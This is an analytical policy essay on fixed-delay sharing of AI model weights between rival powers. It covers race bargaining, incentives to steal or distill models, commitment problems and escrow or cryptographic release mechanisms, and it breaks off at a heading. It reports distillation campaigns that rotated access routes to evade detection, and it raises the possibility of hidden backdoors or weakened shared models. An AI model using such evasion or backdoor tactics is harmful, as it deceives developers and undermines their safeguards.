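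In Stafford and Trager's model, the objection is about κ, which measures how bad losing is. At κ = 4, the laggard accepts a gap of 2. Once κ rises above about 5.8, it accepts only a larger gap, where it has less chance of winning. If κ doubles to 8 for both players, they can still agree at a gap of 3, because the leader also fears losing more. But if only the laggard's κ rises above that threshold, they can't agree at any gap, because the laggard won't concede at a gap below 3 and the leader won't share at a gap above 2.

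A strong fear of second place doesn't rule out a deal if Washington fears it about as much as Beijing does. The objection is strongest if China believes the winner will dominate it permanently while American leaders feel fairly sure of winning.

Chinese officials may also think China is too close to catching up to accept second place. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China appears to be closing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States. A slowdown would therefore cap China's progress just as its advantages become clearer. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk to 2.7 percent. It quotes telecom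 analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader under pressure will "want everyone else to slow down".

This is evidence of how Chinese commentators received American calls for a slowdown, which came with demands for tighter chip controls. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer of American models, since no one has made such an offer. If the offer had no conditions, China could also take the models and keep trying to win, so it would have little reason to refuse. Goldstein and Salib's objection therefore applies mainly to a conditional offer, the only kind that ends the race in Stafford and Trager's model.

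The leader may be just as unwilling. The US government has never said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government with that aim would not promise to keep the gap constant. In November 2026, just before talks with China on AI risks in Shenzhen, the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that earlier rounds had produced few tangible results.

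American leaders may also think they can slow down without offering China anything to do the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own labs and keep its lead, partly because Chinese labs would have less to copy. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader shares only because it fears the consequences of a race. If ChinaTalk is right, American leaders don't fear a race enough to make such a deal.

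## Would it reduce the reason to steal models?

A rival that doesn't want to wait for older models can try to steal the newest one. Sharing older models makes theft less attractive only if it improves what the rival would have without stealing.

### The thief's calculation

Stealing a model is worth the extra benefit it brings over whatever the thief will have anyway, minus the cost of the operation and the risk of exposure:

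net value of theft = B − c − q × D

B is the extra benefit, c the cost of stealing, q the chance of exposure and D the harm exposure would do to the thief.

The extra benefit fades as the thief's own models, or the ones it receives under an offer, catch up with the stolen copy. Suppose the frontier advances by p points a month and the thief would otherwise be ℓ months behind. The stolen model starts p × ℓ points ahead of what the thief would have had, and that advantage shrinks to zero over ℓ months. Added up over the whole period, it comes to

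p × ℓ²/2

Here ℓ is the existing lag or the offered lag, whichever is shorter. A twelve-month offer to a rival that is seven months behind doesn't change the benefit of theft. An offer that shortens the lag has a large effect because the benefit depends on the square of the lag.

The illustrative example below uses Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year and China's average lag of seven months, but the dollar amounts are invented. Each point of advantage is worth $10 million a month to the thief. The operation costs $60 million and has a 25 percent chance of exposure, which would cost another $400 million, so the expected cost is $160 million.

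| Case | Benefit of theft ($ million) | Cost and risk ($ million) | Net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 286 | 160 | +126 |
| Offer with a 12-month delay | 286 | 160 | +126 |
| Offer with a 4-month delay | 93 | 160 | −67 |
| 4-month delay, leader's pace doubled | 187 | 160 | +27 |
| The same, but deliveries stop after exposure | 187 | 370 | −183 |

With a four-month delay, the thief would rather wait than steal. But once the leader has progressed at double speed for four months, stealing becomes worthwhile again, even though the leader has kept every promise to share. The temptation could grow much faster than that. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the gap under a six-month delay is seven times as large at month 18 as at month 6.

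The last row shows what happens if the sharer stops deliveries when it catches the recipient stealing. At the doubled pace, the deliveries are worth $70 million a month to the recipient. Losing them for a year after the stolen model had gone out of date would cost $840 million, so a 25 percent chance of that adds $210 million to the expected cost of theft. That is less than the $385 million by which the deliveries reduce the benefit of theft at this pace, but it is enough to make the expected cost of theft exceed the benefit again. The recipient also loses more from a stop in deliveries as progress speeds up. The threat works only for a targeted transfer, since a sharer can't withhold a public release from one recipient. It also fails if the delay is twelve months, because China would currently lose nothing by going without the deliveries.

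The formula covers a single theft, but a spy who stays inside the leader's network can take every new model, so the advantage never fades. In the example, at the original pace, such access is worth $82 million a month to a thief seven months behind and $47 million to one four months behind. A four-month offer would cut the value of lasting access by 43 percent, compared with 67 percent for a single theft.

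### Could better security make the race worse?

The leader could also deter theft by making its weights harder to steal. However, this might intensify the race. A rival that can't easily steal the winner's weights stays behind for longer, which makes winning more valuable and losing more harmful, so both sides have more reason to hurry.

A country can also steal a model to learn how advanced its rival is. Suppose two countries are level, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Both may speed up to avoid falling behind, and each will then see the other speeding up. A spy who stole the other side's newest model could find out whether that side is far ahead.

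Knowing how many warheads an opponent has can calm a nuclear arms race for the same reason. But a rival that steals a model not only learns what the leader has but also gets the model itself, which it can use to build a better one. This could leave the leader with much less time for safety work. Suppose a rival with the leader's newest model might, at worst, turn it into superintelligence in five months, but would need at least a year to build an equal model itself. Good security would then give the leader 17 months instead of five to test its systems or negotiate.

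It isn't clear which effect is larger. Easy theft probably discourages spending on a lead that won't last, but a leader that has just lost its weights to a rival may feel it has to move faster. Security seems more valuable the closer AI is to automating AI research, because a stolen model would then speed up the thief's research more.

Scheduled sharing might give a rival some of the reassurance it now gets from the chance of stealing models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has an even chance of stealing each new model within a month and otherwise trails by seven months. Its average lag is four months. If the leader secured its weights, the rival's lag would rise to seven months, and an offer to share models after twelve months would not reduce it. The leader would have to share models after four months to leave the rival as well off on average as before.

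A rival that relied on shared models instead of stealing them would get what the leader had four months ago rather than what the leader has now. It would also depend on the leader's willingness to keep sharing. In return, it would get a more dependable supply, since a spy can fail when the rival most needs the model.

A rival that expects to steal the leader's newest model within a month has no reason to give anything up for an older one. So the leader would probably need to secure its weights before it could ask for restraint in return for sharing older models.

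### Thefts that an older model would not prevent

Governments often steal to learn what an adversary is using now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out the kit's design, parts and suppliers, and found details of an unannounced product. A year-old version of the kit would be much less useful to an army facing current drones.

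An intelligence service could want to steal an adversary's current AI model even if its own were better, for example to find weaknesses in a system that the adversary's military relies on. The benefit of such a theft depends little on the capability gap, so a shorter delay would barely reduce it.

Offering older models would work better on companies that mainly want to save money. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory on Chinese distillation. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies said distillation lets Chinese developers keep closing the gap without spending as much on research. A shared model would offer a similar saving if it were recent enough. But the agencies also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and hacking capabilities, where being a few months behind may matter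 a great deal.

Shared weights could also make the next stolen model easier to use. A thief needs suitable hardware and software to run what it steals. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* put the price of the equipment at $4 million to $6 million per rack. A recipient already running a lab's model from last year would have much of what it needed to run this year's, as long as the design had not changed much.

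The older weights might help a recipient imitate the newest model without stealing it. American labs hide their models' full reasoning, but ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions. A recipient could use the older model to generate as many real examples of reasoning as it needed, train a reconstructor on them and apply it to the newest model's answers. It is unclear how well a reconstructor trained on one generation of models would work on the next.

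### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights. On July 22, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model, to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched rapidly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia chips and used similar ones in Thailand.

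A company accused of stealing a model risks government penalties. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering imposing sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said American charges of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

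Kratsios published no evidence with his claim, and several AI experts doubted it. Shen (2026) reports their objection in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*: a model's output is not under copyright, so copying it isn't theft of intellectual property. Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

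The 15 days are a weaker defense than they look. The Standard mentions that the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, so some customers had presumably used it before July 1. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model that already has its basic abilities. Moonshot could not have built all of K3 from Fable's answers in two weeks, but it might have used them in post-training.

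The evidence that Moonshot used Claude is stronger than the evidence that it used Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. In September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, mostly to Opus, the tier below Fable.

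Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That may be the Z.ai (Zhipu) case, in which Infobae says the company first targeted Fable's hacking abilities. If so, the report does not confirm what Kratsios said about Moonshot.

*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that distillation from Claude, probably from Fable, explains some of K3's ability but nowhere near all of it. K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, which suggests that Fable gave it no unusual boost. But the score doesn't show how well K3 would have done without distillation, because earlier Chinese models on that line probably benefited from it too.

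### What the labs wanted when capable models were free

Free models a few months behind the frontier did not end the demand for better ones. Chinese labs already had good free models before Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* names Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as successive leaders among open models. Z.ai thus had the best open model in June, but it still went to American models for training data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

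However, a lab will apparently settle for a somewhat older model when the newest is too hard to copy. Infobae reports that Z.ai found Fable too well defended and turned to Opus 4.6, which was four or five months old by then. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has recorded, targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These cases are probably the best evidence that offering older models could replace some unauthorized copying, but they support a delay of about four months, not twelve.

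If only one company shared its older models, rivals might copy other companies' models instead. The Business Times cites an unnamed source who says that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models once Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If Anthropic shared its older models and Google did not, rivals would have as much reason as before to copy Google's newest model.

Distillation is also much easier than stealing weights. It requires accounts, many of them fraudulent in these cases, but not breaking into the leader's network. A lab that distills whenever it can may never try to steal weights. But according to an American diplomatic cable quoted by The Standard, models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original system", so a lab that wants the full performance still has a reason to steal the weights.

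### Sabotage

A rival that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down, such as by damaging its data centers or corrupting a training run. Fixed-lag sharing gives the rival some reason not to, because if the leader fails to train a model in 2027, the rival won't receive it in 2028. This matters most to a rival that relies on the shared models. A rival that still does its own research would keep advancing while the leader was stuck, and if it feared a decisive breakthrough, it might accept losing a delivery to prevent one. The leader has a motive for sabotage too, and could hide a backdoor in the weights or share a weakened model. American agencies already recommend similar tactics against distillers. Help Net Security reports that, under their advisory, providers can send suspected distillers to weaker models and alter the answers they give to confirmed ones, both without notice. A Chinese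 lab that received American weights would have good reason to check them for tampering before relying on them.

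## Can a sharer credibly promise models it has not built?

A sharer that promises next year's model is predicting its own behavior in a situation it has never faced. It may be sincere and still change its mind once it has the new model and sees what the model can do. The recipient can load last year's model and check that it works, but it has to judge a promise of next year's model by what the sharer will want on the delivery date.

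### Why a rising state cannot bind its later self

Political scientists analyzed this problem to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. One of his answers concerns a state that is about to become stronger.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it, but the war would destroy a fifth of its value. From next year, one state, the rising one, would have an 80 percent chance of winning. It would like to promise an even split forever, which both states would prefer to war today. But next year it could expect 0.64 a year from fighting (80 percent of 0.8), so it would demand at least that much and leave the declining state at most 0.36. The declining state can expect 0.40 a year from attacking now, so it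 attacks if it cares enough about later years.

Had the rising state's chance gone up only to 70 percent, the other would have kept 0.44 and had no reason to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that for sufficiently patient states the promise fails when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the limit is a shift of 25 percentage points. Beyond it, the state that has become stronger is certain to want to go back on its word.

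The distrust in this example comes from the situation. Neither state misjudges the other's strength or motives, so knowing each other better would not remove the distrust. Fearon cites Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid being attacked, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

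In a sharing agreement, the leading developer or state is the one getting stronger, and the recipient can race, steal or sabotage instead of going to war. Fearon notes that a rising state can ease the problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In nineteenth-century Europe, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. Fixed-lag sharing compensates rivals in a similar way, but the sharer can't hand over future models on the day of signing, as a state could with a province, because they don't exist yet.

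Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. The same objection applies here, because the theory gives a recipient reason to doubt the offer, but doubt alone doesn't make racing worthwhile. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power may have no better option than to accept each model when it is shared.

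### The temptation grows with the model

A sharer will keep delivering models as long as it would gain less from withholding the next one than it would lose from the recipient's response. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the sharer gains more from withholding and the recipient's response gets weaker.

The stakes can rise quickly from one delivery to the next, as in Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario. If the leader delivers a six-month-old model every six months and the recipient has nothing better of its own, the deliveries in months 12, 18 and 24 raise the recipient's score on Gan's index by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.71. The last gain is so large because that model surpasses human scientists. By then the leader has had six months to use the model, perhaps to protect itself against anything the recipient could do.

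The promise is therefore least credible when the recipient most needs the models. In ordinary years the leader loses little by sharing the promised models, but the recipient also gains little because it has good models of its own.

The margin for error can be small even without a takeoff. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leader two discoveries ahead loses 8.55 by sharing one, and ends up only 0.8 better off overall by keeping the deal. The leader would do better to break the deal if one discovery were about a tenth more valuable than the others and it could keep that discovery to itself for good.

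A recipient that promises restraint in return also has a commitment problem, because each delivery makes it stronger. Fearon writes that Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A leader might likewise fear that a recipient would take several good models, then resume its own research from a better position.

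### What past deliveries prove

If a sharer has delivered four models on time, that is good evidence that it will deliver a fifth of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it would deliver a model that could decide the competition.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recipient sees a 40 percent chance that the sharer is honest and always delivers, a 40 percent chance that it delivers every ordinary model but will keep the decisive one, and a 20 percent chance that it is erratic and makes each delivery with even odds.

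| | Before any delivery | After four deliveries on time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next ordinary model arrives | 90% | 99% |
| Chance that a decisive model would arrive | 50% | 50% |

The four deliveries nearly rule out the erratic sharer, but they can't be used to tell the honest sharer from the one that is waiting, because both would have made all four.

For the same reason, Fearon argues that a state's signal of resolve is informative only if sending it has a downside that might deter a less resolute state. The recipient would learn more from a delivery that a sharer planning to break its promise later might have refused to make. One example would be the first model that reliably turns software flaws into working attacks, handed over on the agreed date with that ability intact. But even this would be limited evidence that the sharer will keep its promise, since a sharer that expected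 a far more valuable model next year might give up the hacking model to keep the recipient calm.

A company can be "waiting" without planning to deceive anyone. Its leaders may fully intend to share every model, then decide once they have the decisive one that handing it over would be irresponsible. They may not know in advance whether they would share it.

Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheat loses future business. Fearon points out that this fails if one betrayal can eliminate the victim, who then can't punish it. Two gunfighters, for example, might each prefer peace to a duel, but either could shoot the other in the back. Whether AI is like this depends on whether any single model could be decisive. If a leader with the best model still needed trade and cooperation years later, its reputation would keep some of its value.

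### Defaulting without an open breach

A sharer can stop delivering without announcing it. It can keep its best model internal, change what counts as a generation, or deliver a weaker copy.

If the delay runs from public release, the sharer could keep its best model in-house for research and sell something weaker. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh is relevant here, although the two companies in it promise to hold back rather than to share. In the version of the paper's model described earlier, each company sees the other's progress immediately. In an extension, each sees only what the other has deployed, which is L months behind what the other has built.

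Suppose both companies have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research, at a speed g, where full speed is 1. A company that cheats can run at full speed for L months before the other notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g). If the safe pace is half of full speed, six months of secrecy produce a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The other company can then speed up too, but it can't catch up, because neither can go faster than full speed.

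Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race whatever the lag. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint at any lag. In between, restraint can hold only while the lag is no longer than some limit L\*. At that limit, the payoff from cheating, B(L), equals the payoff from restraint, 1/(r − g(α − β)). Here r is the rate at which the companies discount the future, α is how strongly a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how strongly it shrinks with its rival's. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever deployed models are past the safe level, their expression for B simplifies to

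B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL)

with a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Since b is larger than a, cheating pays more the longer it stays hidden.

With values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), the limit is 0.09 units of time at λ = 0.6 and 0.61 at λ = 0.9. The units have no calendar length, but when disaster is 50% more likely, companies can keep their work secret for about seven times as long before restraint fails. Companies that think racing carries little danger would need to see each other's internal work almost immediately for restraint to hold.

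Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the lab. A sharing agreement would need something similar even to establish that a model exists. Without it, a recipient can't distinguish a sharer that is hiding its best model from one that made little progress that year.

If the parties count the delay in generations, the sharer can relabel new generations as refinements. It can also split a model in two, delivering the general version and treating a specialist version for hacking or research as a separate product outside the agreement. Each step is small enough that the recipient is unlikely to end the agreement over it. Suppose deliveries are worth 10 points a year to the recipient, and the sharer holds back 2 points' worth. If the recipient ends the agreement, it loses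 the other 8, so it will probably complain and carry on. The sharer can then hold back a little more the next year.

A weakened copy is harder to spot, because the recipient has never seen the original weights. The sharer could train certain abilities out of the model or deliver a smaller model that imitates it. If the original was sold publicly, the recipient can check the copy fairly well by asking the original a few thousand questions on release day, saving the answers, and asking the copy the same questions a year later. This does not work for a model that was never sold publicly, or for abilities that the public version refuses to use, which are likely to include hacking.

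A sharer may also have an honest reason to weaken a model. A responsible developer might remove knowledge about biological weapons before sharing the weights with anyone. The recipient would have trouble telling whether safety was the real reason or an excuse to remove whatever was most useful. An agreement could list the permitted removals, but the parties would have to write the list before they knew what the model could do.

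### Promises that outlive their makers

The person who makes the promise may not be in office when it comes due. An American president who promised in 2026 to share the best models of 2028 a year later would be leaving the delivery to the next president, who takes office in January 2029. Powell's reasons why bargainers cannot commit to future divisions include international anarchy, the absence of the rule of law, and the inability of one Congress to bind another. A new government could be more willing to share than the old one, but the recipient can't plan on that.

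A company's promise also depends on its government allowing the transfer. The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips, and in mid-2026 it had Claude Fable 5 temporarily withdrawn. It could forbid a transfer of weights the day before delivery, most likely if the model had military uses. The company might welcome the order, because it could keep the model and blame the government.

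A government that promises models has the opposite difficulty, since private companies own them. It would have to buy the weights or compel the company to hand them over, which the company could challenge in court. It also can't know which company to bind. A promise from OpenAI would be worth much less if Anthropic had the best model in 2028, and an agreement that named the current leaders wouldn't cover a new one.

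Barnett and Scher (2025) list credible ways to share benefits as an open research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They ask what could help countries stop threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects and reach a verified agreement.

### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share a ballistic missile shield with the Soviet Union, though the United States had not yet built one. The shield was the goal of his research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Mikhail Gorbachev feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and then block the retaliation.

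The American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), shows that Reagan answered this fear on the first afternoon of their Reykjavik summit. He said the United States had neither the ability nor the intention to strike first. He proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles and added that "we are even prepared to share the benefits of strategic defense". He said the United States would immediately sign a treaty committing itself to share them. When Reagan asked whether the negotiations Gorbachev had suggested would cover this, Gorbachev said he would answer later.

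Later in the session, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the idea of sharing SDI seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment with the Soviet Union.

According to the National Security Archive document, Reagan recalled that the United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons. He said it could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to turn the weapons over to international control. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. Both men were using past conduct to predict what the United States would do with a working shield, but Gorbachev's examples were more recent and concerned technology trade between the same two countries.

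Reagan may well have meant what he said. But his second term would end in January 1989, before there was any shield to share, and his successors would have faced the temptation that Fearon describes. Gorbachev rejected the offer based on how the United States was already behaving alone.

The next day, Gorbachev asked for limits on the research itself. The Nation's *October 11, 1986* says the talks broke down when he insisted on confining SDI research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. The last American text, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), offered a ten-year pledge not to withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defenses, while continuing the research, development and testing it allowed. According to the documents, History News Network reports, a deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust"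 that neither side had developed. In December 1987 the two countries did sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which already existed and which inspectors could count. Wikiwand's *Reykjavík Summit* credits that treaty partly to the meeting.

A Chinese official could answer an American offer of future models much as Gorbachev did, by asking why a country that won't sell China its best chips would share its best AI. The official might also prefer that the United States limit its AI development now rather than share the results later.

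The AI offer would have one clear advantage over Reagan's. Reagan had nothing to deliver in 1986, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up its ballistic missiles in return for a promise. An AI developer can start by sharing models it has already trained, and a recipient that keeps its own laboratories gives up nothing while it waits to see whether the developer shares more.

### What a doubtful promise is still worth

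If a sharer stops sharing in the third year, the recipient still has the models from the first two. It loses only the later deliveries, as long as it has not closed its own laboratories in the meantime.

The insurance value falls more. In the earlier example, a reliable twelve-month offer was worth 2.4 months on average to Chinese planners who saw a 20 percent chance that their lag would grow to 24 months. If the sharer always delivers when the lag stays the same but only half the time when it grows, it keeps its promise nine times out of ten overall. But it fails only when the lag has grown, which is when the promise matters. The average value drops to 1.2 months, and the worst case is again a lag of 24 months.

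A doubtful promise protects a recipient better against falling behind gradually than against a sudden jump in the sharer's capabilities. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also affects their military strength. They never fight as long as a small transfer of land changes the balance only slightly. They may fight over a single mountain pass that changes it a great deal, although Powell finds that the change has to be fairly large when war would do a lot of damage. Similarly, a sharer has little reason to break an agreement over a model that is slightly better than the last, so a recipient that mainly fears falling a little further behind each year could put some trust in the schedule.

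A missed delivery after years of punctual ones can also warn the recipient that the sharer may have something it values more than the agreement. But the sharer might only be waiting for a safety test, and a recipient that assumed the worst could start a race over a delay of a few weeks. The warning would also come late. If the sharer finished a decisive model in January 2028 and had to share it after twelve months, it would not miss a delivery until January 2029.

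## What could bind a sharer to release on schedule?

A sharer can make its promise more believable by giving up control of a model before it has a strong reason to withhold the model. It can leave the model with a custodian, or encrypt it so that others can later open the file without the sharer's help. Laws and contracts can also penalize a missed delivery.

### Escrow with a third party

Software companies have long used escrow. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* presents it as a compromise between a customer that needs the source code to maintain a program it depends on and a supplier that wants to keep the code secret. Overly and Karlyn's *Source Code Escrow Agreements* lists the usual events that release the code to the customer, including the supplier's insolvency, an end to its support for the program and a breach of the license.

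In fixed-lag sharing, a date would trigger the release, which avoids a common problem with clauses triggered by a company's bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law can void such clauses, and it freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company, so a software customer may have to wait for the code just when it needs it.

Governments are a more serious threat to the deposit. An escrow company in the United States would have to obey an American order not to release a model, whatever its contract required. NCC Group, a British security company, offers to store deposits in particular jurisdictions, so the parties could choose a neutral country. The US government could still threaten the escrow company with sanctions or pressure the neutral country.

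The sharer would also need its government's permission to send the weights abroad. Under a plain promise, the government can wait until the delivery date and then forbid the transfer. With a foreign deposit, the government has to decide before the sealed model leaves the country, and can't easily reverse that decision later. But it would then be approving the export of the country's best current model, which is much harder to accept than exporting a year-old one.

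A custodian that could read the weights would be an obvious target for thieves, including the recipient. The sharer can avoid this by encrypting the weights. The recipient could then store the encrypted file, and the custodian would only have to guard a key short enough to write on a card.

Software escrow provides little evidence of how custodians behave under this kind of pressure. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) notes that releases are infrequent and criticizes escrow agents' terms on confidentiality and liability. An agent with limited liability would have little to lose by obeying a government instead of its contract.

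### Splitting the key among several holders

The sharer can split the key to avoid relying on one custodian. Adi Shamir's 1979 method divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them is enough to rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The sharer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. The sharer then takes the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, keeps only their remainders after division by 17, and gives one to each holder. The remainders are 12, 0 and 5.

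The first and third holders can recover the secret together. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line goes from 12 to 5, which is a rise of 10 because the numbers wrap around after 16. The line therefore rises 5 per step, so the secret, its value at x = 0, is 12 − 5 = 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1, so the secret could be any number from 0 to 16. To require three holders, the sharer uses a parabola instead of a line, and requiring more holders takes a higher-degree curve. Real keys are about 77 digits long.

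If any k of n holders can rebuild the key, then k dishonest holders can open the file early, and n − k + 1 can block its release by refusing. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three to do either. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the release fails about 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian.

The holders are unlikely to be independent. A single US government order could stop five American companies at once. If two holders were American, two Chinese and one Swiss, the Swiss holder would have the deciding vote, because it could side with the Chinese holders to open the file early or with the American holders to block its release. Several neutral holders in different countries would be safer.

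Human holders can also refuse for good reasons, for example if they find that the recipient has broken its side of the deal or that the model is too dangerous to release. A conditional offer needs this discretion, since otherwise a recipient that cheats still gets every sealed model. But it also gives others a reason to pressure the holders.

The sharer could let the holders generate the key together, so that nobody ever has all of it. However, Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes an attack in which a dishonest participant makes such a key unusable, and sometimes unrecoverable. The failure can also look like an honest participant's fault. The holders should therefore check that the key works before the sharer locks anything important with it.

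### Time-lock puzzles

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed a lock that doesn't need anyone to hold the key. The recipient gets the encrypted file immediately but has to do a long calculation to find the key.

The calculation is repeated squaring. The sharer multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. It then picks a starting number a and hides the key behind

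b = a^(2^t) mod n

To find b, the recipient starts with a and squares repeatedly, t times in all, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. To make the lock last T seconds on a computer that does S squarings a second, the sharer sets t = T × S.

If p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 6, then n = 77. The six squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so b is 16. The sharer has a shortcut because it knows the primes. It divides 2^6 = 64 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4 and calculates 2^4 = 16. This lets it create a year-long puzzle in a moment. When n is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find p and q from it, so the recipient has to do all the squarings. Using many computers doesn't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

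However, a faster computer does solve the puzzle sooner, and progress stops whenever nobody is computing. Rivest and colleagues note that a ten-year puzzle ties up a computer for ten years, and that a solver who starts five years late finishes about five years late. They thought the method best suited to delays of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents where the timing has to be precise.

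In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35, meant to take 35 years to solve. The solution would open a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose the number of squarings needed to solve it. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, and assumed that computers would get 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster each year after. Over 35 years, this came to about 80 trillion squarings.

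Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle in April 2019, fifteen years early. His computation took three and a half years on an ordinary Intel chip, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Rivest (2019) reports in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that a second team finished on May 10 after only two months, using a chip configured for the task.

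Nobody found a way to skip the squarings, but each one became much faster to compute. Rivest's assumptions imply about 65,000 squarings a second by 2019. Fabrot's chip averaged roughly 750,000 a second, and the second team's averaged about 15 million.

A sharer with a one-year delay would have to guess what hardware the recipient has now, though it wouldn't have to forecast twenty years of hardware. The second team was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot in the same year, although Rivest and colleagues had assumed that an intelligence agency's computers would be only a little faster than a consumer's. The second team would have opened a twelve-month lock set for Fabrot's chip in under three weeks, while Fabrot would have needed about twenty years to open one set for the second team's chip. A state that wanted an American frontier model early would have good reason to build the fastest squaring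 chip it could.

Estimates for the replacement puzzle, set in 2019, also vary. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives at least 15 years, while the transcript of Rivest's talk gives a target of 50.

### Encryption that opens on a date

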